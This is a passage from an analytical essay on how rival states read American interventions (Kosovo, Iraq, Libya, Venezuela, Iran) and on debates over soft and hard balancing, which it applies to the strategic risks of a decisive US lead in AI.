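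The reforms did not end covert regime change. By O'Rourke's dates, about a quarter of the 64 campaigns began after the Church Committee reported. After Congress banned military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, some of President Reagan's officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed the profits to the Contras. A Lebanese magazine exposed the sales to Iran before any American committee did. Still, the targets changed. None of the later campaigns resembled the attempt to keep Allende out of office, and some favoured democrats over dictators. One of these funded Pinochet's opponents in Chile in the 1980s.

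Researchers know of fewer covert attempts to overthrow governments since 1989, but the evidence usually takes decades to appear, so nobody can yet tell how much of the decline is real. O'Rourke writes that every administration since the Cold War has embraced regime change by open or secret means, and she cites Syria in 2012 as one example. Electoral intervention certainly continued. Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended his data to 2014 and found 37.4 percent more cases, including some older ones he had missed.

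Much of this intervention is now public. In an interview for the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Inside Jobs*, Levin said that open threats or promises appear in more than 30 percent of cases since the end of the Cold War. Before Argentina's elections in October 2025, President Trump made clear that a $20 billion rescue package depended on victory for President Milei's party, which won. American voters could read about this, so secrecy cannot explain why they did not prevent it. Open interventions also seem to work better than secret ones, adding about three points more to the favoured side's vote.

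Levin worries about online voting but doubts that AI will make election meddling more common, because he thinks the hard part is knowing which lies will change votes. He may be underrating AI systems that could test thousands of messages on different groups of voters. AI could also make covert operations harder to expose. The public learned about past operations from people such as Mitrokhin, former CIA officers and officials who talked to Hersh. A government that used AI agents for the same work would need to trust far fewer people.

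### Autocratic or aggressive?

Nathan Robinson argues in a 2026 Current Affairs article that Amodei asks the wrong question about who should lead in AI. He says that autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese people would suffer most from the Communist Party's AI-enabled repression. Robinson thinks foreigners should ask whether a state is aggressive, meaning that it threatens people beyond its borders, and he considers the United States far more dangerous by that test. He says that China has "nothing remotely comparable" to the Vietnam War, Washington's overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after September 2001, or the seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026, which Trump ordered without asking Congress first.

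A country that holds elections will not necessarily treat foreigners well. The research on the democratic peace gives an autocracy no reason to feel safe from a democracy, and O'Rourke's data show that even elected governments were not safe. Anyone who argues that elections at home lead to good treatment of foreigners must show how, and the evidence for that link is weak.

Robinson is also right about this century if we count the people each state has killed abroad. China's last large war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. But he is wrong to call the China threat "baseless". He does not mention Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people that Beijing claims, surrounds with military exercises and has never ruled out invading. Chinese and Indian troops fought on their disputed border in 2020, and at least 20 Indian soldiers died. Chinese coastguard ships have repeatedly rammed Philippine boats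 and fired water cannon at them in waters where an international tribunal rejected China's claims.

China also punishes countries economically. It blocked or taxed Australian barley, wine and other goods after Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and it cut off most trade with Lithuania in 2021 over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. Since 2023, Hong Kong authorities have offered rewards for the arrest of activists living in Britain, Canada and elsewhere, so internal repression sometimes extends abroad. None of this is as serious as the invasion of Iraq, but it is aggression by Robinson's own definition.

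Other autocracies do not support a simple contrast either, since autocratic governments can be as aggressive abroad as democratic ones can. Way and Casey (2018) found that Russian interference in elections expanded dramatically from 2015 and began to target established Western democracies for the first time since the Cold War. In 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

A harder problem for Robinson is that the two states whose records are compared were in very different positions. The United States has had bases, fleets and client governments around the world since 1945. China was poor for most of that time, and American forces stood between it and Taiwan. China's restraint may reflect a real reluctance to use force or it may reflect weakness, and an outsider can't tell which from the historical record. A decisive lead in AI would remove the outside pressure that helped produce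 that restraint.

A state's internal politics would matter more if it no longer had to fear anyone else. Robinson's view that autocracy is mainly a problem for the people who live under it would then be less convincing. A dominant democracy would at least keep some means of discovering and punishing what its own government had done. In Chile's case, though, the Senate committee published its findings two years after Allende died, and Pinochet stayed in power for more than 14 years after that.

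## What did rivals learn from Kosovo, Iraq and Libya?

A foreign government may not learn about a covert operation for decades, but it can watch an open war as it happens. Officials in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran cite the wars in Kosovo (1999), Iraq (2003) and Libya (2011) in particular when they explain why they distrust American promises.

Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto that authorisation. The Council's approval differed across the three wars, which affects what a rival could reasonably conclude from each.

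### Kosovo, 1999

In 1998 Serbian forces under Slobodan Milošević were driving ethnic Albanians from their homes in Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia. The Security Council demanded a ceasefire but never authorised force, because Russia and China threatened to veto it. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days. According to T.V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, Russia and China asked the Council two days after the bombing began to demand an immediate halt, but lost the vote 12 to three. An independent international commission later called the war illegal but legitimate, because diplomacy had failed and the bombing ended the oppression of Kosovo's Albanians.

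Russian leaders saw a resemblance between Kosovo and Chechnya, where they were fighting Muslim separatists of their own, and feared that NATO might intervene there or in another former Soviet republic. Moscow suspended its cooperation with NATO and held military exercises with four of its neighbours, though it also helped persuade Milošević to accept NATO's terms. In 2000 it adopted a new military doctrine that put more emphasis on nuclear weapons. Paul notes that the doctrine's list of threats included sending troops into other states in violation of the UN Charter.

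China had a more direct grievance. On the night of 7 May an American bomber hit its embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said the CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency and had used outdated maps. President Clinton apologised and the United States paid compensation, but China never accepted the explanation. It broke off military exchanges and human rights talks with the United States, and worked more closely with Russia. Fiona Cunningham, who studies Chinese military writings, argues that the bombing also showed how little leverage China had over the United States, and that this helped drive China's investment in conventional missiles, cyberattack and anti-satellite weapons.

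### Iraq, 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm, sent inspectors back, and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not comply. The resolution did not authorise force. The United States and Britain sought a second resolution but gave up when France and Russia threatened to veto it. They invaded in March 2003, arguing that resolutions from 1990 and 1991 already authorised force.

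The main justification for invading Iraq was that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. A rival could take this as evidence that Washington had either lied or been mistaken. Either possibility would worry a government whose safety depended on American judgements about its weapons.

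President Putin called the Iraq war a serious political mistake. North Korea's foreign ministry said in April 2003 that the war showed that disarming under inspection leads to war rather than preventing it. But North Korea had been working towards a bomb since the 1980s, and had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, two months before the invasion. The war may therefore have confirmed a policy it already had.

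Two other governments seem to have drawn the opposite lesson. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, although Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years. In the short run, fear of the United States may have encouraged disarmament. Gaddafi's overthrow and killing in 2011 made such agreements much harder to repeat.

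### Munich, 2007

Putin made the best-known Russian statement of the grievance at a security conference in Munich in February 2007. In *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy* (Putin, 2007), he described a unipolar world as one with a single centre of authority, force and decision-making. He said that the United States had overstepped its borders in every way, that "no one feels safe" because nobody can rely on international law for protection, and that some countries would respond by acquiring weapons of mass destruction. He insisted that only the UN could legitimately authorise force. He also complained that NATO had expanded eastwards despite what he described as assurances given in 1990, but he offered to lead new measures against nuclear proliferation jointly with Washington.

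The part about weapons of mass destruction is a fair statement of the security dilemma and fits Waltz's realism. It is less clear that Putin cared about the principle. Stephen Blank, in *From Munich to Munich*, interpreted the speech as a demand that the West abandon Central and Eastern Europe to Russia. Eighteen months later, Russian troops invaded Georgia without seeking Security Council approval. The speech was not a sudden change of mind, because Russian officials had said most of it before, according to PONARS Eurasia (2017).

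### Libya, 2011

When Gaddafi disarmed, he let American and British experts remove his nuclear equipment, and Western governments lifted sanctions and welcomed him back. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) says that he visited Paris in 2007 and obtained a $10 billion deal with France. It also cites a South Korean newspaper report that the country's foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, went to Libya to ask Gaddafi to persuade Kim Jong Il to disarm too.

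In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces killed protesters and then advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none. It authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, imposed a no-fly zone, and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained. *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (United Nations, 2011) reports that the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had told him who would enforce the resolution or what the limits would be. China's ambassador had similar doubts but did not veto it, because the Arab League had asked for action. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, said that Libyans should decide Libya's future.

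NATO's aircraft stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the bombing went on for seven months. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. They added that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power and that NATO would keep operating while he stayed. Western and Arab governments armed or advised the rebels, who captured and killed him in October. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change.

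The allies could argue that protecting civilians required helping to end Gaddafi's rule, because he would go on attacking his own people for as long as he held power. The resolution set no date or condition for ending the use of force, and Russia had noticed this before it abstained. But the more broadly states interpret "all necessary measures", the less the governments that allow a limited mandate can rely on its limits.

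Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called the country's disarmament "an invasion tactic", as PRI (2011) reported, and said that Washington had used sweet words to disarm a country before attacking it. The charge is historically unfair, because nobody in 2003 was planning for an Arab uprising eight years later, and the disarmament deal never promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. His nuclear programme was also primitive, and he might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had kept it. But the inference about deterrence is harder to dismiss, because a Libya with nuclear weapons would have been a much riskier target.

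In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea's disarmament. North Korean officials were furious, and the quarrel contributed to Trump briefly cancelling his first summit with Kim Jong Un. A year earlier, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, had said publicly that the lesson of Libya and Ukraine was never to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke those assurances, so the lesson concerns strong states in general as much as the United States.

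For AI, Libya may be the most relevant of the three cases. Under lead-then-share, China and others would be asked to renounce the strongest systems in return for civilian benefits and a promise of non-interference. Gaddafi renounced his strategic weapons in return for trade and acceptance, and less than eight years later the governments that had made the deal were bombing his army.

### The Syria vetoes

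Russia and China changed their behaviour within months. On 4 October 2011 they vetoed a resolution that condemned the Syrian government's killing of protesters. The text did not impose sanctions or authorise force. Under it, the Council would have considered its options after 30 days, including measures under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only non-military steps.

In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011), Churkin said that nobody could consider Syria apart from Libya, where the demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war. President Medvedev made the same case on television. According to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011), he said the sponsors had refused to add a Russian clause ruling out military interference, so they must have wanted to keep that option open. Rice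 called the comparison with Libya a ruse by governments that would rather sell arms to the Syrian regime.

Russia sold arms to Syria and had a naval facility there. It vetoed more than a dozen draft UN resolutions on Syria, including one that would have extended an investigation into who had used chemical weapons. Fear of another Libya can hardly explain a veto of that kind. Russia and China had also protected friendly governments before the Libya intervention. IDSA's *Reading the Veto on Syria* notes that they jointly vetoed draft resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008.

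South Africa is better evidence that the Libya intervention had damaged trust. It had voted for Resolution 1973 and, unlike Russia, had no naval base in Syria to protect. In October it abstained on a draft resolution on Syria, and its ambassador said that governments had abused earlier Council resolutions and gone far beyond their mandates. He suspected that punitive measures against Syria were a prelude to something else. The Council had authorised force in Libya only 19 days after imposing sanctions.

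### Venezuela and Iran, 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela's air defences, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Caracas, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Venezuela's interior minister said at least 100 people had died. President Trump announced that the United States would run Venezuela until a safe transition, according to a statement by the UN Secretary-General (Guterres 2026).

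Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries' Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* collects what governments said at the Security Council two days after the raid. The American ambassador called it a law enforcement operation against an illegitimate president. Russia's ambassador said that the United States could not set itself up as a "supreme judge" with the right to invade any country, though Russia was in the fourth year of its own invasion of Ukraine. China accused Washington of trampling on Venezuela's sovereignty, and Brazil called the raid an extremely dangerous precedent. The American allies France and Denmark also criticised it, while Argentina praised it.

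Arab News' *North Korea links missile launch to ‘recent geopolitical crisis’* (2026) reported that North Korea fired hypersonic missiles the next day, and that Kim Jong Un said the "recent geopolitical crisis" showed why his country needed nuclear forces. The timing is weak evidence of a reaction, because an army can rarely prepare such a test overnight and because South Korea's president was about to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing, which gave Kim another reason to want attention. 38 North's *North Korea’s Initial Reaction to US Operations in Venezuela* (2026) found that North Korea's official statement on the operation was quick and unusually vague, but tougher than its statement after American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

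On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran on a far larger scale and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump urged Iranians to "take over". Neither the Security Council nor Congress had authorised the attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, it came two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva for talks that the Omani mediators called productive. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, and Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) records that they later extended it indefinitely.

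Kim told North Korea's parliament in March that the Iran war proved he had been right to resist American pressure and "sweet talk", according to The Morning's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Korea’s decision* (2026). He called his country's nuclear status irreversible. In Iran the argument continued into the autumn. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said Iran could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the fighting resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider withdrawing and to build the necessary deterrent. It said Iran could no longer place any hope in the international bodies responsible, 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*.

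Iran's case supports more than one lesson. Iran had neither built a bomb, as North Korea did, nor given up its programme, as Libya did. It had enriched uranium far beyond what its power reactor needed, while denying that it wanted a weapon. A cautious government might conclude that staying near the threshold is the most dangerous choice, which could be a reason either to stop early or to build a bomb quickly. But Iran was attacked during negotiations, which makes it harder for the next government to assume it is safe while it is talking to Washington.

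China's response was mostly verbal. The Ideas Letter argues that China has accepted a world divided into spheres of influence, since it did not seriously resist over Venezuela or Iran, and that it might expect the same tolerance if it invaded Taiwan. The essay offers little evidence about what Chinese leaders think. Still, a rival that watches a strong state take what it wants may decide to imitate that state rather than fear it.

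### How much should a rival's confidence fall?

Even a government that began with a good opinion of the United States could lose its trust in the country after a few wars, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a rival is 70 percent sure that Washington is restrained. It thinks a restrained America would have a 20 percent chance of starting an unauthorised war in a given period, and an unrestrained America a 60 percent chance.

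The rival starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of restraint. Each time it sees such a war, it multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.6, or one third, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

| Unauthorised wars seen | Odds that Washington is restrained | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 1 | 7 to 9 | 44% |
| 2 | 7 to 27 | 21% |
| 3 | 7 to 81 | 8% |

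The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the rival thinks that even a restrained America would start such a war half the time, perhaps because dictators keep committing atrocities, three wars lower its confidence in American restraint only to 57 percent. Much of the argument between Washington and its critics is about how likely a restrained America would be to start such a war. Defenders of the Kosovo war think a decent government would have fought it, so they learn little from it about American restraint.

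The example also assumes that each war is separate evidence of the same kind. Libya does not fit, because the Security Council authorised that war, and rivals learned from it how far Washington and its allies would stretch a mandate. Different presidents ordered the wars, and the attacks of September 2001 made the invasion of Iraq politically possible. An observer might reasonably have blamed George W. Bush rather than the United States for the invasion, and revised that opinion when he left office.

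Periods without a war are also evidence. In the example, a restrained America avoids an unauthorised war in 80 percent of periods and an unrestrained one in 40 percent, so each quiet period doubles the odds that America is restrained. Five quiet periods after the three wars would bring the rival's confidence in American restraint back up to 73 percent. Counting only wars therefore makes any powerful state look worse than it is.

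### When the United States held back

The United States has shown a good deal of restraint since 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the first President Bush obtained UN Security Council Resolution 678, which authorised force to drive the Iraqis out. The Soviet Union voted for it and China abstained. In 1991 the coalition freed Kuwait and stopped, although the road to Baghdad was largely open. Bush gave the limits of the mandate as one of his reasons. This is the best example of a dominant America obeying a limit that others had agreed to. The United States and its allies then blurred that limit by enforcing no-fly zones over Iraq for more than a decade without clear authorisation.

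The United States did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, and it did not fight Russia over Georgia in 2008 or Crimea in 2014. In 2013 President Obama prepared to bomb Syria for using chemical weapons, then accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons instead. Some of these decisions were shameful and others prudent, but none is what we would expect from a state that attacks whenever it can.

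Paul describes how Russia proposed an alliance with China and India after Kosovo, and how the idea faded as all three came to think that the United States was very unlikely to intervene in Chechnya, Xinjiang or Kashmir. They did not fear for their existence, partly because they had nuclear weapons. Their experience suggests that rivals care more about whether America is restrained towards countries like themselves than whether it is restrained in general.

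The lessons that rivals drew from Kosovo, Iraq and Libya are a problem for a plan that aims at decisive superiority. Those interventions did not directly threaten Russia or China, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI allowed the United States to find their missiles or disable their command systems, they would join the countries that Washington could attack without unacceptable losses, and its past treatment of those countries would matter much more to them.

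### Learning or pretext?

Governments have reasons to exaggerate these grievances in public. Russia's use of Kosovo is the clearest case. In 2008 President Medvedev cited Kosovo when he recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia. In 2014 the Crimean authorities cited the International Court of Justice's opinion that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not broken international law, although Russia had told the same court that the declaration was unlawful and still does not recognise Kosovo. When Putin announced the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he listed Belgrade, Iraq, Libya and Syria as examples of Western lawlessness. He was starting a war without a mandate himself, so he cannot have objected to such wars on principle.

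Private statements are better evidence of belief than public ones. Declassified American records show that on the day the bombing of Yugoslavia began, Clinton phoned Yeltsin to tell him that NATO had decided on air strikes. Yeltsin replied that he had worked hard to turn Russians towards the West and was now losing all of that progress. He was pleading with Clinton, so he may have overstated the damage, but he had staked his career on good relations and had little reason to invent it.

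In 1999, Chinese officials and scholars held a long debate about whether the world was still moving towards peace. The American analyst David Finkelstein reconstructed it from Chinese publications and interviews. The participants concluded that peace and development remained the main trend, so China should keep its focus on the economy, but that American interventionism was increasing. They seem to have drawn a fairly moderate lesson, and a government looking only for an excuse to rearm would hardly have needed the debate.

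Russia's abstention on Libya suggests that its distrust was not yet complete. Medvedev allowed the resolution through, while Putin, then prime minister, publicly compared it to a call for a crusade. The Russian journalist Mikhail Zygar, who interviewed people close to the Kremlin, writes that Gaddafi's death enraged Putin and convinced him that Gaddafi's fatal error had been making concessions to the West. Such accounts are second-hand and come from people with their own reasons to talk. Gaddafi's death also cannot explain Russia's first veto on Syria, which came more than two weeks earlier.

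Russian leaders most plausibly did fear regime change but were insincere when they claimed to be defending the law. The fear matters most for a promise about AI. If the grievances were only pretexts, better American conduct would have gained little trust, and the record would not be worth worrying about now. But if the fear was partly real, each war made later American promises harder to believe, even for a government behaving just as badly itself.

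### Do states form reputations at all?

Scholars who have tested this disagree. Jonathan Mercer studied crises before the First World War and argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. If he is right, a rival would treat the invasion of Iraq as proof of America's character, but attribute the 2013 decision not to bomb Syria to a reluctant Congress. The quiet periods in the calculation above would then hardly raise the rival's confidence.

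In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press doubted that an opponent's past behavior matters much in a crisis. He studied records of how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the 1930s and during the Berlin and Cuban crises, and found that they looked at the opponent's present power and interests. For example, when German leaders were deciding whether Britain and France would fight in 1938 and 1939, they discussed military strength far more than the times those countries had backed down.

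Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because a state known for firmness may never be challenged. Using data on many countries over a long period, they found that states that had backed down in one dispute were more likely to face another challenge. This seems the stronger evidence that past conduct affects how other states behave, since it includes cases in which no challenge came.

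All three studies concern resolve, meaning whether a state will carry out a threat. A promise to share AI's benefits and leave others alone depends on a reputation for restraint, which can conflict with a reputation for resolve. The invasion of Iraq, for example, may have made American threats more believable and American assurances less so. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding extends to restraint, the wars since 1999 have made foreign governments less likely to believe a lead-then-share promise. If Press is right, those governments would largely ignore the wars and judge the promise by what the United States could do to them at the time. A decisive lead in AI would then give them more to fear than any earlier American advantage.

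## How did other states respond to American primacy?

For two decades after the Soviet collapse, no group of major powers formed a military alliance against the United States, though governments that feared American power could have acted against it. Their actions are better evidence of how they saw American power than their speeches, because building an army takes far more money and effort than denouncing the United States at the UN.

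### The missing coalition

Realists expected hard balancing, which means opposing a stronger state through arms build-ups and military alliances. By 2004, Paul points out, the United States accounted for more than 47 percent of the world's military spending, yet France, Germany, Russia, India and China had neither formed a coalition nor raised their own budgets much in reply. (China's budget was growing fast, but from a low base.)

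Layne later admitted that he was wrong to predict that new powers would emerge to balance the United States, but he still defends his reasoning and thinks China's rise may gradually be confirming it. His prediction looks closer to right in 2026 than it did twenty years ago. But he originally said that balancing might take fifty years, which makes the prediction hard to refute. A country with China's economy would also probably have built a large military whatever Washington did.

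In his 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*, Stephen Walt revised balance-of-power theory into a balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states balance against threats and that power is only one part of a threat. A state also looks more dangerous if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack, and seems to have aggressive intentions. The United States had the power and the offensive forces, but oceans separated it from most other great powers, and few governments thought it wanted to conquer them. On this theory, Washington could provoke opposition by acting more aggressively, even without becoming any stronger.

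Paul gives two reasons besides nuclear weapons why the major powers did not fear for their existence. The United States had given no material support to separatists in China, India or Russia, and everyone had seen in Vietnam and Afghanistan that even a superpower could not occupy a hostile country for long.

### Soft balancing and the Iraq war

In 2005 several scholars argued that other states had already begun balancing against the United States, but that their colleagues had missed it because they were looking for a military challenge. The scholars had in mind soft balancing, in which states use institutions, diplomacy and economic measures to frustrate a stronger state's policies without challenging it militarily. In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) argued that the major powers had already begun using such measures to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies.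 He warned that if President Bush kept up his aggressive unilateral policies, soft balancing could lay the basis for hard balancing.

Paul's definition puts more weight on limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the UN, whose members hint that they could strengthen them. He expected soft balancing when a dominant state's conduct is worrying but does not threaten other major powers' sovereignty, when the state supplies public goods that nobody else can replace, and when it cannot easily retaliate.

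Several states opposed the American plan to invade Iraq in 2003. On 5 March the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Russia declared that they would not let the Security Council pass a resolution authorising force against Iraq, and China took the same position the next day. France and Germany had also held up an American request for NATO to send surveillance aircraft and anti-missile batteries to Turkey, but eventually gave way. French President Jacques Chirac persuaded a summit of 52 African countries, three of which had seats on the Security Council, to endorse his position.

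Turkey's refusal was the most surprising. American commanders wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south, which meant moving troops through Turkey. On 1 March more members of the Turkish parliament voted for the plan than against it, but 19 abstained, which left it three votes short of the required majority.

None of this stopped the war. Paul argues that it reduced the invasion's legitimacy and made it harder for Washington to find peacekeepers, because many governments would not send troops without UN approval. He also counts the June 2004 resolution, which returned some sovereignty to an Iraqi government, as a partial victory. These were real setbacks for Washington, but they would do little to reassure a government hoping to prevent an American war.

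### Brooks and Wohlforth's test

In the same journal issue, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) made the most thorough attack on the idea of soft balancing. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* complained that the idea's supporters counted almost anything that caused difficulty for the United States as balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that a state must be acting because it sees American power itself as a threat to its security if the term is to mean more than ordinary disagreement. They also asked whether each policy would significantly constrain the United States, and whether the government behind it would give up other goals to pursue it.

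They then compared soft balancing with four rival explanations:

- economic interest, whether of the whole country or of a powerful industry
- regional security problems that have little to do with the United States
- sincere disagreement with a particular American policy, and bargaining over it
- domestic politics, where opposing Washington wins votes

Russia's arms sales to China and India shifted some military power away from the United States, which made these partnerships look like the best case for soft balancing. But Russia's arms industry was desperate for customers, and in 2001 only 10 percent of its firms received orders from the Russian state. Brooks and Wohlforth judged that Moscow would have been just as eager to sell if the United States had cut its defence budget by two-thirds. The 2001 treaty between Russia and China had no mutual defence clause, and Russia tended to sell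 its more advanced weapons to India, which many Russian analysts saw as insurance against China. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body that includes Russia and China, dealt mostly with border disputes and terrorism, and supported the United States after September 2001.

Russia was also building a nuclear reactor for Iran at Bushehr, despite American pressure. The contract was worth up to $1 billion to Russia's nuclear industry, which had few buyers at home, and nobody in Moscow could explain how an Iranian bomb would make Russia safer. When evidence of secret Iranian nuclear work emerged in 2002 and 2003, Russia pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections and arranged to take back the reactor's used fuel.

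The European Union planned a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops because European governments worried that the United States would not deal with the next crisis in the Balkans. This was almost the opposite of the motive that soft-balancing theorists proposed, which was to check American power. Spending on peacekeeping units also left European governments less money for the advanced weapons they would have needed to rival American forces.

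Brooks and Wohlforth examined governments' responses to the Iraq war one by one. German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was heading for defeat in the 2002 election when Vice President Cheney called for preventive war, and Schröder saved his campaign by opposing it. In Turkey, the ruling party's leaders backed the American plan. The opposition and the generals left them to take the blame for an unpopular measure that everyone expected to pass, and some members of parliament may not have known how abstentions counted. After the measure failed, the generals tried to reverse the result. Aslan (2024) likewise describes Turkey after the Cold War as bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger power, partly to benefit from American hegemony and partly to appease the United States.

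Russia had an oil contract in Iraq worth about $12 billion, and Saddam Hussein's government owed it some $8 billion. Russia joined the opposition to the Iraq war only after France and Germany had agreed to lead it, and it kept cooperating with Washington on other matters.

France is the hardest case for critics of the soft-balancing thesis, because Chirac did talk about a world with several centres of power. But his government had prepared to join the invasion and discussed sending 15,000 troops. When it learned in January 2003 that Bush would go to war regardless of what the inspectors found, it offered to voice its disapproval and stand aside if Washington did not seek a second UN resolution. Bush sought one anyway because Tony Blair needed it for domestic political reasons. A government determined to check American power would hardly have considered helping the United States occupy Iraq.

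Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that soft balancing played no discernible role in any of the four cases. They conceded that balancing would have contributed to the outcome over Iraq if hard bargaining counted as balancing. They wanted the United States to show restraint, but thought other countries would not force it to.

Brooks and Wohlforth's account of the 2003 dispute over Iraq is persuasive, but their test may be too strict. They look for governments that made sacrifices to constrain the United States, while soft balancing is attractive because it requires little sacrifice. Their test also excludes indirect harm. Chirac feared that an occupation of Iraq would lead to more terrorism in France, and they count this as a policy dispute because the danger came from terrorists and not from American forces. That distinction is reasonable for testing a theory about fear of conquest, but a country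 can have good reason to worry about a dominant state's mistakes even if it never expects an invasion.

### Does the idea survive?

In *Waiting for Balancing*, Lieber and Alexander (2005) argued that other states had not balanced against the United States because its strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups. Most other countries either shared Washington's aims or had no direct stake in the conflict. They also thought soft balancing looked like the usual friction between states, which had existed long before 1991. In the 1960s, for example, France pulled out of NATO's military command and bought up American gold, yet nobody concluded that it had become an enemy.

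Twenty years later, Paul, He and Wivel (2025) replied in *Soft balancing in the regions*, the introduction to a special section they edited in the journal *International Affairs*. They admit that the first scholars in the field defined soft balancing too loosely. They now reserve the term for cases where states deliberately and consistently use institutions, diplomacy or sanctions over time to blunt a threatening power and make its conduct less legitimate. They also object that critics judge soft balancing by whether it works, although hard balancing often fails too.

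The new definition is better, but the Iraq case barely meets it, because France and Germany did not oppose the United States consistently and were hurrying to repair relations with Bush within two years. Latin America offers a stronger example. Paul and colleagues cite research by Max Paul Friedman and Tom Long, who found that Latin American governments campaigned between 1898 and 1936 for new international norms against American military intervention. The campaign helped persuade a much stronger United States to refrain from intervening from the 1930s into the 1950s, though that restraint lapsed in Guatemala in 1954.

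After the Iraq war, none of America's allies turned to the hard balancing that Pape had warned would follow. Russia did move in that direction. The political scientist Alexander Korolev argues that its foreign policy under Putin fits the definition of hard balancing, and in 2024 Russia signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea. China has built up its forces and its nuclear arsenal. So the states that balanced militarily were mostly those that already had serious territorial or political quarrels with Washington, roughly as Lieber and Alexander would have expected. The review article *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) suggested that scholars might rescue a weak version of balance-of-power theory at best, and this record seems to support that.

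In another article in the special section, Kai He and Huiyun Feng argue that competition between the United States and China through Asian institutions has had good effects, including giving countries in the region new reasons to cooperate. But they say this depends on each side still being able to destroy the other with nuclear weapons. If AI removed China's ability to retaliate, Beijing would have much less reason to keep the competition within those institutions.

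### Is there a point where balancing begins, or stops?

Other states may have chosen not to resist American power after 1991 because it did not worry them, or because they thought resistance was hopeless. Defenders of American primacy usually prefer the first, more reassuring explanation. Fiammenghi argues for the second in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*.

Fiammenghi argues that a state becomes safer as it grows stronger, until its allies fear its control more than they value its protection and neutral countries take sides against it. Further growth then makes it less safe. If it keeps growing, it eventually becomes so strong that no coalition could defeat it, and other states have to come to terms with it. In his account, states start balancing against a power when it holds about a third of the military capabilities in the system, a figure he takes from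 Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of European land powers. He thinks balancing becomes futile at about 45 percent, and that the United States had already passed that level.

Fiammenghi's upper figure of 45 percent depends on how much of its strength a coalition can use. If the leader has a share *p* of all military power, everyone else together has 1 − *p*. A coalition loses some strength to quarrels and poor coordination, so suppose it can use only a fraction *k* of its members' power. It can match the leader only if *k*(1 − *p*) is at least *p*. With perfect coordination, the limit is 50 percent. A limit of 45 percent implies that the coalition can use about 82 percent of its strength, which seems generous. If it could use only half, resistance would become futile at 33 percent, the share at which Fiammenghi expects resistance to begin.

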